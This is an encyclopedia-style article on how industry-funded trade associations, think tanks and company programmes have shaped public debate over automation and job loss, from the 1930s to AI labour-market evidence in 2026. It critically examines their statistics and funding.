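# Industry-funded think tanks and foundations in public debate over automation risk

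## The organisations and the debates they joined

Since at least the 1930s, companies that make or use labour-saving machines have paid other people and organisations to speak about the harm those machines might do. For most of that time the debate was about technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Since 2023 it has also included the risk that people lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. "Automation risk" covers both, along with any other harm that might come from machines replacing human work or judgement.

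An organisation is industry-funded when a substantial share of its income comes from firms, or the owners of firms, with a stake in the question it discusses. This funding does not settle whether its claims are true. Some paid speakers have told the public that machines create more work than they remove, while others, including the heads of AI companies, have warned about their own products.

### The kinds of organisation

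Trade associations, which the firms of an industry finance to represent their shared interests, are the oldest of these bodies. In the United States, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), founded in 1895, represented factory owners generally. Tedlow (1976) reports in *The National Association of Manufacturers and Public Relations during the New Deal* that more than 3,000 businesses paid for its advertising in the mid-1930s through dues and contributions. Associations often set up a second body to raise money or do educational work. NAM created the National Industrial Information Committee in 1935 to raise money for its publicity, and today it has the Manufacturing Institute, a charity concerned with training and recruitment.

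A company foundation gives away money that came from one firm or from the family that owns it. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which advises the US Congress, lists the Ford and Mars foundations among its examples of private foundations. A foundation's name can mislead readers about its current ties to a company. The Ford Foundation once owned most of the Ford Motor Company's stock, but it sold its last shares in 1974.

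Companies also pay universities directly. In 1964 the computer maker IBM promised Harvard $5 million for a Program on Technology and Society, which studied the effects of the kind of machine IBM sold. Think tanks, which produce research and argument meant to influence public policy, usually have many donors. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), which started in 1946 with money from General Motors and other large corporations, promotes free markets in general. Machines were one of its many topics, but it published a post-war speech whose author complained that the "same old blind, unreasoning fear of machines" had come back.

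The newest form is the research programme that an AI company runs itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started its Economic Futures Program in 2025 to fund and publish work on what AI does to jobs. The sponsor and the publisher are the same company, so the source of funding is clear.

### What US law makes them disclose

How far a US nonprofit may lobby and campaign depends on its tax status. Section 501(c) of the US tax code lists the kinds of nonprofit that pay no income tax. Charities, under 501(c)(3), may lobby only to a limited extent and may not campaign in elections (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Social welfare organisations, under 501(c)(4), and trade associations, under 501(c)(6), may lobby without limit, and they may campaign as long as it is not their main activity. AI companies and their investors have also put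 money into several super PACs for the 2026 elections. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

The rules on donors group organisations differently from the rules on lobbying. The table draws on *New IRS Rule Allows Many Nonprofits to Withhold Donor Information*, a summary by the law firm Nossaman. The IRS is the federal tax agency.

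| Legal type | Typical body | Does the IRS get donors' names? | Does the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3), public charity | Think tank, university, a trade association's educational arm | Yes, for gifts of $5,000 or more | No |
| 501(c)(3), private foundation | Company or family foundation | Yes, for gifts of $5,000 or more | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) | Advocacy group | No | No |
| 501(c)(6) | Trade association | No | No |
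| Super PAC | Election spending committee | Reports to the Federal Election Commission instead | Yes |

The two "No" entries for the IRS are recent. Until 2020, advocacy groups and trade associations sent the agency their large donors' names. Under regulations that the Treasury published on May 28 of that year, they report only the amounts, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). They must still keep the names on file in case the IRS examines them. The change did not affect public access, because the IRS had always kept the names confidential.

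Private foundations publish their grants, and trade associations must list their larger grants to other American organisations on their annual returns. Companies file neither disclosure, so the public normally learns of a company's direct gift to a think tank only if one of the two chooses to disclose it. A donor list on a think tank's website is therefore useful, but the absence of one proves little.

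Super PACs report their donors, but the original source of a contribution may stay hidden, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes. If a software company gives $10 million to an advocacy group, and the group later gives $10 million to a super PAC, the super PAC truthfully reports the advocacy group as its donor, and the company's name may not appear anywhere.

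### Five periods of alarm

Sponsors spend on this subject when the public is worried about it, and American worry has come in waves.

The first debate began before the Great Depression. The New Republic's *Victims of the Machine* (1927) estimated that factories employed about 10 percent fewer operatives than in 1919, although their productivity was high and rising, and noted that nobody had reliable figures on where the missing workers had gone. Four months later a New York Times headline read "March of the machine makes idle hands" (reproduced in History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*). By 1933, after the crash of 1929, about a quarter of the labour force was out of work and some people were calling for a "science holiday", a pause in invention, as the historian Amy Sue Bix told a congressional briefing reported by the American Historical Association (2017).

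The second wave ran from 1954 to 1966 and used a new word, "automation". D. S. Harder, a Ford vice president, coined it in 1946 after seeing the controls at an engine plant in Cleveland, according to Holmes (2024), in *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation*. Unemployment passed 6 percent in the recession of 1954, and NAM published a pamphlet defending automation that year. Fear of automation peaked later. Unemployment was 5.0 percent in June 1959 and 7.1 percent in May 1961, after ten months of recession, according to the blog Conversable Economist. In February 1961, Time magazine ran an article on "The Automation Jobless". President Kennedy asked Congress for a retraining programme, and President Johnson set up a national commission on automation. When the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8 percent.

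In the early 1980s, the automation debate was about industrial robots and cheap microprocessors. The United States was in its worst recession since the Second World War, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982. The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the farm horses that tractors had replaced.

The fourth alarm started in 2013, when two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that computers put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk. Unemployment was still above 7 percent because of the 2008 financial crisis. Martin Ford's 2015 book *Rise of the Robots* extended the argument to nearly all jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times review, *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* (2015). People were still debating a "robot tax" as unemployment fell towards 3.5 percent in 2019.

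The present alarm dates from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a single paragraph, they asked whether to automate away all the jobs and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. During the older debates, it was mostly novelists who had raised the second question.

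*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, which Joel Mokyr and his co-authors wrote in the middle of the 2010s alarm, observes that such worries have often appeared when economic growth was flagging. That fits the first four waves, at least at their start, but not the fifth. American unemployment was 3.4 percent in January 2023, the lowest for more than fifty years, so high unemployment did not set off the current argument.

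### The defence of machines in the 1930s

Business had already organised its response by the time of the first alarm over mechanisation. *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (Bix 2000), the standard history of the American debate, describes a powerful public relations campaign in which company leaders and prominent scientists and engineers used advertisements, speeches and world's fair exhibits to insist that mechanisation would eventually bring happiness and national success. Bix's chapter on the business side is titled "The machine has been libeled".

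Frank Jewett, a vice president of the telephone company AT&T, led the scientists who helped plan the Chicago world's fair of 1933, and they treated it as a chance to improve technology's image, according to MIT Technology Review's *Technology as Hope* (2005). At the New York world's fair of 1939, almost 27 million people saw General Motors' Futurama, a ride above a model city of 1960 crossed by motorways, and some queued for two hours.

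NAM worked through employers. Its ten-minute film *Men and Machines* (1936), narrated by the broadcaster Lowell Thomas, argued that labour-saving machines cut costs and give Americans more leisure, and closed with a montage of consumer goods. According to the National Film Preservation Foundation, which hosts the film, it went out to employers as part of a "Business Facts Program" and was remade in 1947.

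This was one item in a much larger budget. NAM spent $36,500 on public information in 1934 and $793,043 in 1937, by which time publicity took more than half of its income. In 1937 alone, media owners also gave it over $3 million in free billboard space, newspaper space and radio time. Hagley Library's *The National Association of Manufacturers and Visual Propaganda* (2014) reports 45,000 billboards seen by an estimated 65 million people each day, a somewhat doubtful figure, since it would have been half the country. Most of this material had little to do with machines, so counting the whole budget as a defence of machinery would be very misleading. Tedlow shows that the main targets were labour unions and the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, and that the central theme was that industry's managers were the nation's true leaders.

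The campaign took its numbers from research. The National Industrial Conference Board, which employers had founded in 1916, published a book called *Machinery, Employment and Purchasing Power*. It reported that only 10,651 of the 3,633,896 people who said they were unemployed in the 1930 census, less than a third of one percent, gave the introduction of machinery as the reason. A newspaper column, *Only 21 Per Cent of Nation's Workers Employed on Farms*, presented the book's long-run argument to general readers. In *Machine Tools*, Younger (1939) used the census figure in a statement for the American Society of Tool Engineers, whose members designed and ran the machines in question.

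The census figure is weak evidence. The count took place in the spring of 1930, before the worst of the Depression, and it relied on workers knowing why they had lost their jobs. A man whose employer closed because a mechanised rival had undercut it would have blamed slack trade. The researcher Meredith Givens thought machines might explain at most 10 to 15 percent of joblessness, according to extracts from Bix's book published by Econlib. That estimate was meant to calm people down, yet it is more than thirty times the Board's number. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap shows how much the choice of measure can affect the result. Younger did concede that industry had neglected the workers whom machines displaced.

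Organised labour also paid for publicity. The head of the musicians' union led a campaign against "robot music", meaning recorded sound in theatres. It cost more than $500,000 in one year, according to a 1931 magazine article that Gizmodo has reprinted in part. NAM did not spend that much on public information in any year before 1937.

### Telling selection from influence

Younger presumably believed in machine tools before he chaired anything for the tool engineers. Sponsors are hard to judge mainly because they may have held their views before they had a role in promoting them.

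Suppose a hundred economists study whether a new packing machine will cut warehouse jobs, and fifty conclude that it will and fifty that it will not. The machine's maker then gives grants to ten of them, and all ten publish papers that find no harm. The maker may have chosen ten who had already concluded that jobs were safe, so that nobody changed their mind, which is selection. Or it may have chosen ten at random, about half of whom expected job losses but softened their findings to keep the money coming, which is influence. Researchers call it a funding effect when sponsored studies lean measurably towards the sponsor, but the measurement alone cannot show whether selection or influence caused it.

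Researchers can sometimes tell whether a grant influenced an economist's conclusions from what the economist wrote before receiving it, what happened to applicants who were turned down, or whether the contract let the sponsor see drafts or stop publication. Awarding grants by lottery would settle much of the question, but sponsors rarely do it.

Selection is the more innocent explanation, but it still tilts a debate. If 100 economists are evenly split and each publishes one paper, ten grants that each pay for two more papers from the reassuring side will produce 70 reassuring papers and 50 worried ones. A journalist who counts papers will find 58 percent reassuring, even though the economists are still evenly split and all honest. A foundation that wants stricter rules on AI can do the same by funding economists on the worried side.

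Three questions are worth asking about every sponsor, whatever its side: who paid, what did the paid speakers say, and what followed? For NAM in the 1930s, the first is unusually well documented because a Senate committee investigated the association and published its spending. The film and many of the advertisements survive, so the second can be answered too.

The third question is much harder to answer. Tedlow thought only a tentative answer was possible. In his view, constant repetition probably changed some minds, but the campaign's extremism also gave defenders of the New Deal something to rally against. Robert Lund, NAM's president in the early 1930s, credited publicity with part of a turn to the right in 1938. An internal report of 1944, quoted by Hagley Library, was more pessimistic, finding that the association's attempts to equate the New Deal with slavery made "few converts" among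 people in the middle. The fear of machines did fade, but by 1940, on Bix's account, the approach of war had begun to make labour-saving machinery look like a virtue, so any credit given to the film or the fairs has to allow for the effect of the war.

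## The argument that machines create more jobs than they destroy

When people worry that machines will take their jobs, businesses usually reply that machines create more jobs than they destroy. The argument is that a machine makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and employers hire workers to meet the new demand. Most economists accept some version of this, and American employment kept rising through two centuries of mechanisation. But industry's writers often supported the argument with figures that could not prove it, and the conditions that made it true in the past may not last.

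### The texts of 1954 to 1966

The National Association of Manufacturers' pamphlet *Calling all jobs* (1955, foreword dated November 1954) opens with Frankenstein's monster and a worried man who wonders whether machines will some day "destroy us altogether". Almost everything after that is about employment, so the pamphlet responds to a fear of losing control of machines with statistics about jobs.

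The writer admitted that machines destroy jobs, but compared the process to the Hydra, which grew two heads for each one cut off. The main example was the car. By 1930 the number of chauffeurs, which in the census meant paid drivers of cars and trucks, had risen by 887,000, while the number of men driving horse-drawn wagons had fallen by 309,000. The writer explained the gains by falling prices. Manufacturers sold 5,000 electric refrigerators at $550 each in 1921, and made 6.2 million at an average price of $258 in 1950. The writer also quoted Philip Murray, a union leader in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, who said in 1951 that he did not know of "a single, solitary instance" of a great technical advance throwing people out of work.

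Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, made the same case in a speech of February 1955, which FEE printed that May as "More Machines Mean More Jobs". The speech and the pamphlet both tell of an inventor in Danzig (now Gdańsk) whose loom could weave several webs at once, and whom the poor drowned "in a nearby creek". Both cite Oliver Evans's water-powered flour mill, which Fairless dated to 1784, as evidence that automation was not new, and both mention the player piano, the household thermostat and the growing number of telephone operators. Fairless may have worked from the pamphlet, or both writers may have used a third text. The pamphlet's bibliography includes *Trends in Technology and Employment*, which the Council for Technological Advancement had published six months earlier, so the industry's writers were at least reading one another's work.

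The Danzig story is doubtful. Karl Marx tells it in *Capital* from an Italian book of 1636, a quarter of a century before the date in the pamphlet. In his version the killer is the mayor, who feared that the loom would put people out of work.

The Council belonged to the Machinery and Allied Products Institute, a trade association of machinery makers. Together they sponsored the most ambitious of these texts, *The automation hysteria* by the economist George Terborgh, which the institute published in 1965 and the commercial publisher Norton reissued as a paperback in 1966. *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* (2018), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes Terborgh's target as the belief that production would outrun people's capacity to consume, so that part of the population would have to stay idle.

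The sociologist Daniel Bell reviewed Terborgh's book in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He found it a useful compilation, but he disliked its "somewhat strident tone" and complained that it gave the impression that automation was no problem at all. He agreed with Terborgh, however, that automation was not causing the unemployment of the time.

Yale Brozen, a professor of business economics at the University of Chicago, made a similar argument in a May 1965 lecture, available in edited form as Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*. He said that automation moves workers around without adding to unemployment, and that minimum wages and union contracts had priced unskilled people out of work. In *Automation*, Brozen (1966) mocked the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1949 prediction of "a decade or more of ruin and despair", writing that the ruin was at least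 seventeen years late.

### Testing the job counts

Fairless said that between 1939 and 1953 the population grew by 22 percent and the number of jobs by 35 percent. In manufacturing, where automation had gone furthest, employment grew by 73 percent.

Fairless's comparison mostly measured the end of the Depression. About 17 percent of the American labour force was out of work in 1939, and about 3 percent in 1953. If unemployment had been 3 percent in both years, the number of jobs would have grown by only about 15 percent, which is less than the growth in population. That difference does not show that machines were destroying jobs, because the baby boom had added millions of children to the population.

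The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) noted that since 1850 the U.S. population had grown sevenfold, from 23 million to 161 million, while the number of workers had grown ninefold, from 7.5 million to 67 million. It concluded that jobs increase faster than people. The share of Americans counted as workers did rise, from 33 to 42 percent. But families were larger in 1850, so children made up more of the population, and census takers recorded little of the work that women did on farms.

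A count of jobs also leaves out the fall in working hours. Factory workers worked roughly 65 to 70 hours a week in 1850 and about 40 in 1953. If other workers' hours fell as much, the total hours Americans worked rose only a little over fivefold, more slowly than the population. Americans took part of the gain from machines as free time. Most of them were surely glad to have it, but it is a different outcome from the one in the pamphlet.

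Telephone operators were a favourite example, because dial exchanges seemed certain to replace them. Fairless reported that their number had risen by 159,000, or 79 percent, between the censuses of 1940 and 1950, which implies about 360,000 operators in 1950. He and NAM's writer were making their case too early to see the number of operators collapse. By the 2020s the United States had only a few thousand.

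Brozen's own figures contradict his claim that technical change had, in effect, created 20 million jobs in ten years. He calculated that if wages had risen more slowly, employers would have offered 91 million jobs in 1965 instead of 71 million. But he put the number of unemployed people at only a little over 3 million, so nobody was available to fill most of the other 17 million jobs.

Critics at the time asked who was paying for the new jobs. Optimists often cited the government's 1964 Manpower Report, which recorded 4.3 million extra jobs outside farming between 1957 and 1963. Ben Seligman, in Commentary, pointed to a table in the same report that broke down the total. Federal, state and local governments had hired 46 percent of the extra workers, and their purchases from companies accounted for another 19 percent. Non-profit institutions supplied 16 percent and part-time jobs in the private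 economy 14 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for everything else. Higher productivity may have helped to pay the taxes behind the government jobs, but that is different from private customers creating jobs by buying more goods as prices fell.

### When a better machine adds jobs to an industry

Rose (1965), in *Why Automation*, described the mechanism more carefully than the others. He argued that all employment comes from customers, so a firm that uses machines to cut its prices will win customers, which will create jobs. Rose was the director of economic education at Associated Industries of Missouri, a state trade association, and FEE published his article.

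It depends on how strongly the customers respond. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Let *A* stand for output per worker, and follow what happens when it goes up:

1. An industry that sells *Q* units needs *L* = *Q*/*A* workers.
2. If competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls in line with productivity, so it is proportional to 1/*A*.
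3. If *e* is constant, sales are proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*, and therefore to *A*^*e*.
4. Dividing by *A* gives employment, which is proportional to *A*^(*e*−1).

Take an industry in which 1,000 workers make 100,000 units a year. A new machine doubles each worker's output, and the price halves.

| Elasticity *e* | Units sold afterwards | Workers needed | Employment compared with before |
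|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141,000 | 707 | 71% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283,000 | 1,414 | 141% |

The same machine therefore removes almost three in ten jobs in one industry and adds four for every ten in another. If firms have enough market power to keep the price unchanged, sales do not grow and half the jobs disappear, however strongly demand responds to price.

An industry's elasticity can also change. When few households own a refrigerator, a lower price brings in new buyers, but once nearly every kitchen has one, a further cut brings in few more. Demand for food reached that point long ago. According to Brozen, farms employed half of all American workers a century before his lecture and a twelfth by 1965.

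Bell's account of the car industry fits the formula. Union economists said that car makers had produced as many cars in 1963 as in 1955, with 17 percent fewer workers. Because output had not grown, rising productivity reduced the workforce. When demand for cars picked up, employment in Detroit rose again.

Rose's examples were American industries that had lost customers to competitors: coal to oil and gas, transistor radios to Japan, and steel to Europe and Japan. A price cut works best in such cases, because a seller who undercuts a rival can take the rival's customers. Demand is much more elastic for one firm than for all sellers of the product together. Some of the jobs the firm gains are therefore jobs its competitors lose, so a study of individual firms will tend to make machines look better for employment than they are.

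### From one industry to the whole economy

Total employment can hold up even when an industry sheds workers. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) uses lawyers as an example. If AI makes legal services cheaper, clients have money left over for restaurants, home repairs or health care, and the businesses that provide those things hire more people.

This argument is old, and one of its first supporters, the economist David Ricardo, abandoned it. He originally thought that cheaper goods would free income for spending elsewhere, so that everyone would gain after a difficult transition. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that he later decided machinery was "often very injurious" to labourers because it could shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

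Somebody also has to buy the extra output. Bell calculated in 1965 that if the hourly output of 70 million workers rises by 3 percent a year, employers can produce last year's goods with about 2 million fewer people. He also expected another 1.5 million people to join the labour force annually. On the estimate he used, national output had to grow by 4.5 percent a year to stop unemployment from rising, and it had done so in only three of the previous eight years. Bell blamed the Eisenhower administration's tight economic policies, and wanted the government to spend more on housing, transport, medical care and education. Fairless and NAM's writer assumed that machines would create the extra demand by themselves.

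Another difficulty is that displaced workers may not be able to take the new jobs. ITIF holds that technology has no effect on total employment after an adjustment period of roughly two years. Even if that is right, the total can recover while particular workers remain worse off. Bell mentioned the linotype operators who set type for newspapers, whose entire craft was about to vanish. New nursing jobs at a hospital two states away would be little help to a fifty-year-old typesetter.

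### The argument's modern sponsors

ITIF is the nearest modern equivalent of Terborgh's institute, although it covers far more than machinery. In its 2018 essay, ITIF called his book "compelling" and repeated its central argument, but also quoted John Snyder, a maker of automation equipment who had told the Senate the opposite. It has also given a mocking "Luddite Award" to people it regards as enemies of technology.

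The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gets at least part of its money from companies. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists 61 donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, and 55 of them are companies or trade associations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, the chip designer NVIDIA and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. ITIF had revenue of $6.65 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Information Technology And Innovation Foundation*. If each of the 55 gave just over $10,000, their gifts would come to about 8 percent of that. The real share is probably much higher, but outsiders cannot calculate it because ITIF does not publish the amounts.

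ITIF begins its June 2026 article by disputing a prediction about job losses from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which is an ITIF donor. Still, Anthropic and most of the other technology companies on the donor list would gain from the faster adoption of AI that the article recommends.

In its first count of AI jobs, published in December 2025, ITIF estimated that AI had created about 119,900 jobs in the United States in 2024 and destroyed about 12,700 (ITIF 2025). Over 110,000 of the new jobs were in building data centres. Those jobs come from construction spending, and a boom in office building would have created them too. Developing, training and running AI models accounted for about 8,900 jobs, fewer than the 12,700 lost.

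The loss figure is shaky as well. It came from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. The 1930 census had the same weakness when it asked the unemployed why they had lost their jobs. An employer may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may not mention AI at all.

In the same series, employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about eleven times ITIF's total for 2024, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). This was 21 percent of all announced cuts, though the overall total fell to 692,510, 41 percent below the same months a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). ITIF's comparison might still favour AI for 2026, because companies are spending much more on data centres, but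 the 2024 figures are out of date. The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* repeated the construction figure in 2026 but noted that investment had grown since.

In its June 2026 article, ITIF relied on a study by Kharazian and colleagues, who followed firms for two years after they adopted AI. Firms that used AI intensively increased total employment by 10.2 percent and entry-level employment by 12 percent, while light users showed no significant change. ITIF concluded that AI "is not destroying entry-level or non-entry-level employment". The study cannot support such a general claim, because growing firms have more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire. A firm that benefits from AI may also be taking customers from competitors, who then hire less.

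Technology industry associations seem to use the same study. TechNet's *AI in Action*, from a trade association of technology executives, cites June 2026 research with the same finding under the heading that AI is "changing work but not eliminating jobs". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used older evidence to argue that innovation has not historically caused widespread unemployment (CEI, 2026). Its example was the arrival of the automobile, which NAM's writer had also used 72 years earlier.

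The Association For Manufacturing Technology, which represents makers of factory equipment, made a version of this argument in AMT's *Navigating Automation Adoption* (2024). Its principal economist, Christopher Chidzik, reported that employment among makers of durable goods had risen by nearly 8 percent since January 2021, and that it tended to be higher when the average machine cost more. He took the higher cost as a sign of more automation. But in January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, manufacturers had not yet replaced many of the workers they laid off in 2020, so this baseline has the same problem as Fairless's 1939. An earlier column in the same series had also argued that firms automate faster when workers are scarce. If so, high employment leads to more machines, and the correlation is not evidence that machines lead to employment.

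People without industry money have reached similar conclusions. In 2017 researchers at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close links to labour unions and some union funding, argued that automation was not the cause of high joblessness or inequality, and that talk of robots distracted people from policies that had weakened workers' bargaining power. The institute had its own interest in that explanation. But a trade association and a union-backed institute are unlikely to share a bias, so their agreement that robots had not caused mass unemployment by 2017 carries some weight.

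### What the data show about AI so far

The national figures do not show mass unemployment from AI. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026. However, employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The rate excludes people who stop looking for work, so it could miss some of the harm, although the report does not link these departures to AI.

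Studies of the whole economy have mostly found that AI has had little effect on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale and Brookings looked at the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. It also cites several studies that found losses for freelance writers and translators and for junior staff.

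The most detailed evidence on junior staff comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6 percent since November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

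The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it to assist their own work.

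Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. A company that stops recruiting graduates announces no job cuts, so it does not appear in Challenger's count. Any comparison of "jobs created" with "jobs lost" that takes its losses from announcements therefore has a serious gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the decline. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate uses of AI that replace workers from uses that assist them, so the finding depends partly on a classification that an AI company made.

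Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern against public data. They measured the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for older workers. This showed a relative fall of about 16 percent by the end of 2025. The same calculation showed falls of roughly 15 and 18 percent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, which came before generative AI. In a household survey, the recent decline was about 12 percent by one method and only 2 percent by another.

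A general slump in hiring can therefore produce much the same numbers without AI. In the earlier episodes, however, exposed industries also lost older workers, while this time older workers' employment held up. That is what one would expect if AI were replacing the simpler tasks that firms used to give beginners, but Meng and Chen do not think the data can establish the cause, and their method cannot rule out the effect of higher interest rates.

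### Why the argument may fail for AI

In 1954, NAM's writer reassuringly told workers, "All man has to do is stay smarter than a machine!" The historical argument depends on this condition more than its supporters usually admit. Cheaper goods increase demand for output, and employers met that demand by hiring people because machines could not do most of the new work. Rose offered unlimited human wants as proof that automation cannot cause unemployment, but those wants guarantee only that there will be plenty to produce, and machines could do the producing.

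The formula for a single industry rests on the same assumption. It divides output by output per worker, so every unit needs some human labour. If software can do the entire job, the industry in the last row of the table can nearly triple its sales without employing anyone.

For decades, dialling reduced the labour in each telephone call, but Americans made so many more calls that the companies kept hiring operators. Bell joked that without the dial system it would have needed every woman in the country. Once equipment handled almost all calls from beginning to end, further growth in calls could not bring the jobs back.

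People have predicted complete automation before, and they were wrong. Brozen listed the fear that computers would outperform human intelligence among the common mistakes of 1965. Bell replied more specifically that no major American industry had a fully automated process, citing *Fortune*, and that a Labor Department study had found that only 14 of the 36 largest industries could even use computers to control production. He was right, but his evidence was about the computers of 1965, so it is of little use for judging much more capable ones.

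Ludwig (1966) noticed that one side described what full automation could do in future, while the other replied with what limited automation had done so far. Similarly, in the AI debate, ITIF answers predictions about the next five years with data about the last two. Neither the low unemployment rate nor the 19 percent shortfall among young workers can settle what will happen if AI systems become able to do most of what experienced workers do.

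The speed and breadth of automation could also matter. A wagon driver of the 1920s could learn to drive a truck, and a farmer's children had years to find factory work. The displaced lawyers in ITIF's example need restaurants and hospitals to be hiring, which is plausible as long as machines are not taking over work there at the same time. Ricardo's second thoughts also apply. If most of the gain from AI goes to the companies that own it, and they spend it on more chips and data centres, the money may not reach the restaurants at all.

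Economists reasonably argue that some work would remain for people even if AI could do everything better. Chips and electricity would be scarce, so it would pay to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. But this principle, known as comparative advantage, does not imply that the remaining work would pay enough to live on. Leontief's farm horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

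*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, distinguishes three views: that AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones. It points out that all three could happen at once. The most useful figures will probably be those for experienced workers in occupations where AI replaces tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found no comparable gap for these workers by June 2026. If one opens while national demand is strong, neither the workers' age nor a slump will explain it, and the record of the last two centuries will be much less reassuring.

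## Companies that warned of job losses

Some executives have publicly warned that their own companies' products destroy jobs. In the 1960s one of the most quoted was John I. Snyder Jr., the president of US Industries, which made automation equipment. He said that automation was eliminating 40,000 American jobs a week, and his company and a labour union set up a foundation to deal with the consequences. Since 2025 the heads of AI companies have made similar forecasts about their products. Opponents of higher minimum wages have used the same warning to argue against raising them.

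### Snyder and the TransfeRobot

*Automation and Technological Change*, a congressional publication on the 1955 hearings, lists Snyder as a witness. In 1959 his company introduced the TransfeRobot, a robot that moved small parts and placed them precisely. Snyder said it would help to free workers from "mechanized drudgery", and the company planned to launch it on Labor Day. Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011) reports that the robot's designer, Edwin Shelley, estimated it could displace at least three million workers.

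In 1963 Snyder publicly attacked four beliefs about automation that he considered myths: that it would not eliminate many jobs, that building and maintaining the machines would create new ones, that displaced workers could retrain for better-paid work, and that they could move to where the jobs were. He said that modern equipment needed very little maintenance, and that the people who lost their jobs were usually older, unskilled and badly paid, and so the least able to move. He also spoke of "silent firings", meaning people who were never hired because a machine had taken the job. Economists are now looking for a similar effect in the payroll records of workers aged 22 to 25.

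US Industries and the International Association of Machinists, a large union of skilled metalworkers, jointly backed the American Foundation on Automation and Employment, which was meant to retrain displaced workers. Noble reports that the company paid "dues" to the foundation on every TransfeRobot it sold. Turner (2008) instead says that Theodore Kheel, a prominent labour mediator, created the foundation in 1962 with union leaders and executives from several industries. Both accounts may be partly right, if Snyder and the Machinists had the idea and Kheel broadened it. The Machinists' president was still the foundation's co-chairman in 1966.

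A few makers of clocks, typewriters, cars and sweets bought TransfeRobots, but US Industries gave up the robot business in 1963 for financial reasons, so the dues cannot have raised much. Other money must have paid for most of the foundation's later work, which included promoting job training, studying how computers affected middle managers, and running conferences for managers and union officials. By 1970 Kheel had moved the foundation into Automation House, a six-storey former mansion in Manhattan, which it shared with a group that paired artists with engineers. Turner writes that Kheel had come to see automation as inevitable and ultimately beneficial, provided that people reimagined it in more humane terms, a much more hopeful view than the earlier warning of 40,000 lost jobs a week.

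Snyder's position was a little odd from the start. He listed the idea that retraining would lead displaced workers to better jobs as one of four myths, yet the purpose of his foundation was retraining.

### Where 40,000 a week came from

Robinson (1965) wrote in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a report for the Detroit Free Press, that Snyder had no meaningful statistics to support his figure.

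Snyder's figure of 40,000 jobs a week may have come from simple arithmetic. It equals 2.08 million a year, and Robinson mentions a common claim that automation was destroying 1.5 to 2 million jobs annually. It is also close to Daniel Bell's estimate that a year's growth in productivity lets employers make the same goods with about 2 million fewer people. A weekly figure calculated this way is the number of jobs that economic growth must replace each week to keep employment level, but most people who heard Snyder would have thought he was counting workers who had already lost their jobs to machines.

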